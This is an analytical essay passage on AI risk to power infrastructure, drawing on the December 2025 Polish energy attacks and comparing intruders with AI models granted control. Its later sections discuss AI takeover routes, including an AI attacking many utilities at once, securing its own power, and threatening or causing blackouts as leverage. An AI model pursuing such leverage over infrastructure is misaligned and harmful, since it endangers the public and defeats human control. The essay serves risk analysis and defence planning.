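On 29 December 2025, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms and two plants that produce both heat and electricity. The electricity distributors lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk, but that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the grid at the time. At the larger of the two plants, which heats the homes of nearly half a million people, security software blocked a program designed to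 erase data.

At the smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, the attackers stopped several PLCs at around 7 am and locked the staff out of them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. About half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and restoring their programs from backups. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers remained in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers kept both heat and power.

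The company first assumed that a contractor had made a mistake during maintenance. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, people might still blame the outage on a maintenance error. CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but erased their logs.

The cases support a modest version of the second premise. Access was enough to open breakers, stop a turbine and shut down a refinery, but none of the intruders kept control of the equipment for long. These cases may understate the danger, because they include only attacks that somebody discovered and disclosed, and several fell short because the attackers made mistakes or held back. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, shows that an intruder with detailed knowledge of a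 process can destroy equipment as well as switch it off.

### Intrusion compared with granted authority

| | Intrusion | Granted authority |
|---|---|---|
| Process knowledge | The intruder has to work out how the plant behaves | Engineers supply the data, the limits and feedback on mistakes |
| Persistence | Usually ends once staff find the intruder and restore the equipment | Can last for years |
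| Detection | Commands may stand out because nobody authorised them | Harmful commands come from an account that staff trust |
| Independent safety systems | An intruder may reach them too, as at Petro Rabigh | Normally outside the model's reach |
| Manual fallback | Works if staff still know how to run the plant by hand | May weaken as staff come to rely on the model |
| Scale | Each site needs its own break-in, unless sites share a weakness | One vendor's model may already run many sites |

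The knowledge an intruder needs depends on the aim. According to CyOTE, the groundwork for the 2015 attack in Ukraine began as early as May 2014, about 19 months before the blackout. The law firm Hunton's summary, *NERC Report Highlights Lessons Learned from Ukraine Electric Utility Cyber Attack*, puts the reconnaissance of the utility's systems at about six months. In Poland the attackers spent only about a week exploring the smaller plant's network, but stopping every reachable PLC takes less knowledge than damaging a particular machine. AI could shorten this preparation, as it seems to have done at Monterrey, though a model can't predict from office files how a badly documented valve will behave.

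One clear advantage intruders have over an authorised model is that the owner's limits may not apply to them. In the reactor example, a learned optimiser has to keep its setpoints within the permitted range. An intruder who can reprogram the controller can remove that restriction, and then only the separate safety system, the relief valves and the size of the steam pipe limit the damage.

Having many small utilities with separate owners partly protects against large-scale intrusion. But an AI system could attack many of them at once, so a low success rate would hinder it less than it would a human team. If it tried 1,000 utilities with a 3% chance of getting into each, it would get into about 30.

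Manual recovery depends on having enough people. Suppose attackers open the breakers at 50 substations, and a crew needs an hour to reach and restore each one. Fifteen crews would finish in four hours, while five would need ten. After the Ukrainian attack, SANS warned that utilities that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

After the same attack, CISA advised preparing for a control system that is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". Such a plan would help equally against an intruder and an authorised model that had gone wrong.

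### Whether permission still matters

Those who see granted authority as the main concern reply that an authorised model is given advantages an intruder has to work for. It keeps its access when passwords change. Staff repair its sensors and correct its errors, and when the plant behaves oddly they are likely to suspect a faulty pump before they suspect the model. As they come to depend on it, switching it off becomes more disruptive. An intruder in the same network has to hide, and it loses control of the equipment if somebody restores the controllers from a backup.

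This is a good reply if the worry is lasting influence over equipment. It is much weaker against someone who only wants to cause damage, because a blackout requires neither trust nor dependence. For example, if a trusted model wasted 1% of the output of a 1,000 MW system unnoticed for a year, the loss would be 87,600 MWh, worth about $4.4 million at $50 per MWh. An intruder who blacked out the whole system for four hours would interrupt only 4,000 MWh, but if customers value uninterrupted power at $10,000 per MWh, the blackout would cost them $40 million, about nine times as much.

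The authority granted to an AI system still matters, because it affects how much harm an intruder can do. Ukraine's distributors recovered within hours because their staff could still run the network by hand. A utility that had handed this work to a model and let its crews go would recover more slowly from the same attack. The connection that carries an authorised model's setpoints is also another route an intruder could use. Even an owner who worries only about outside attackers therefore has reason to be careful about what to delegate.

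The argument is a reason not to take too much reassurance from inventories such as the one New York has ordered. A list of every AI system with permission to move equipment would not include a system that breaks in. A utility whose AI is all advisory could still be highly exposed to AI-assisted attack, and that exposure depends mostly on its network security and its ability to recover.

### Infrastructure in arguments about AI takeover

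Writers who worry that AI systems could seize power from people have described both intrusion and granted authority as routes. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists hijacking infrastructure among the things an AI system with exceptional hacking skill could do. In Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), people instead hand over more and more to automated systems because the systems work well, until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. This requires no break-in, though Christiano allows that a serious cyberattack might set off the failure.

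An AI system trying to take over by attacking infrastructure would face a problem that ordinary saboteurs don't, because it runs in data centres that need electricity, cooling and people to replace broken parts. If it blacked out a continent, it could soon shut itself down unless it had first secured its own power supply. Threatening a blackout, or causing a small one as a distraction, would make more sense for it than destroying the grid. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, 2025) lists integration with important physical systems and the ability to keep operating without human maintenance among the things an AI system would need to cause human extinction. Nothing in the cases above comes close to operating without human maintenance.

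Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more sceptical of this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argue that people can limit the power of even very capable systems. Their methods are mostly familiar from industrial safety and computer security, such as fail-safes, monitoring and giving each system only the access its task requires. The bypass argument challenges this position, because restricting access helps only if the restrictions hold. AISI's results show that they may not hold on an undefended network, while the failed attempt at Monterrey shows that a single barrier can still be enough to stop an intrusion. A test of a frontier model against a replica of a real plant, defended by the plant's own operators and security staff, would be better evidence for either side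 than anything published so far.
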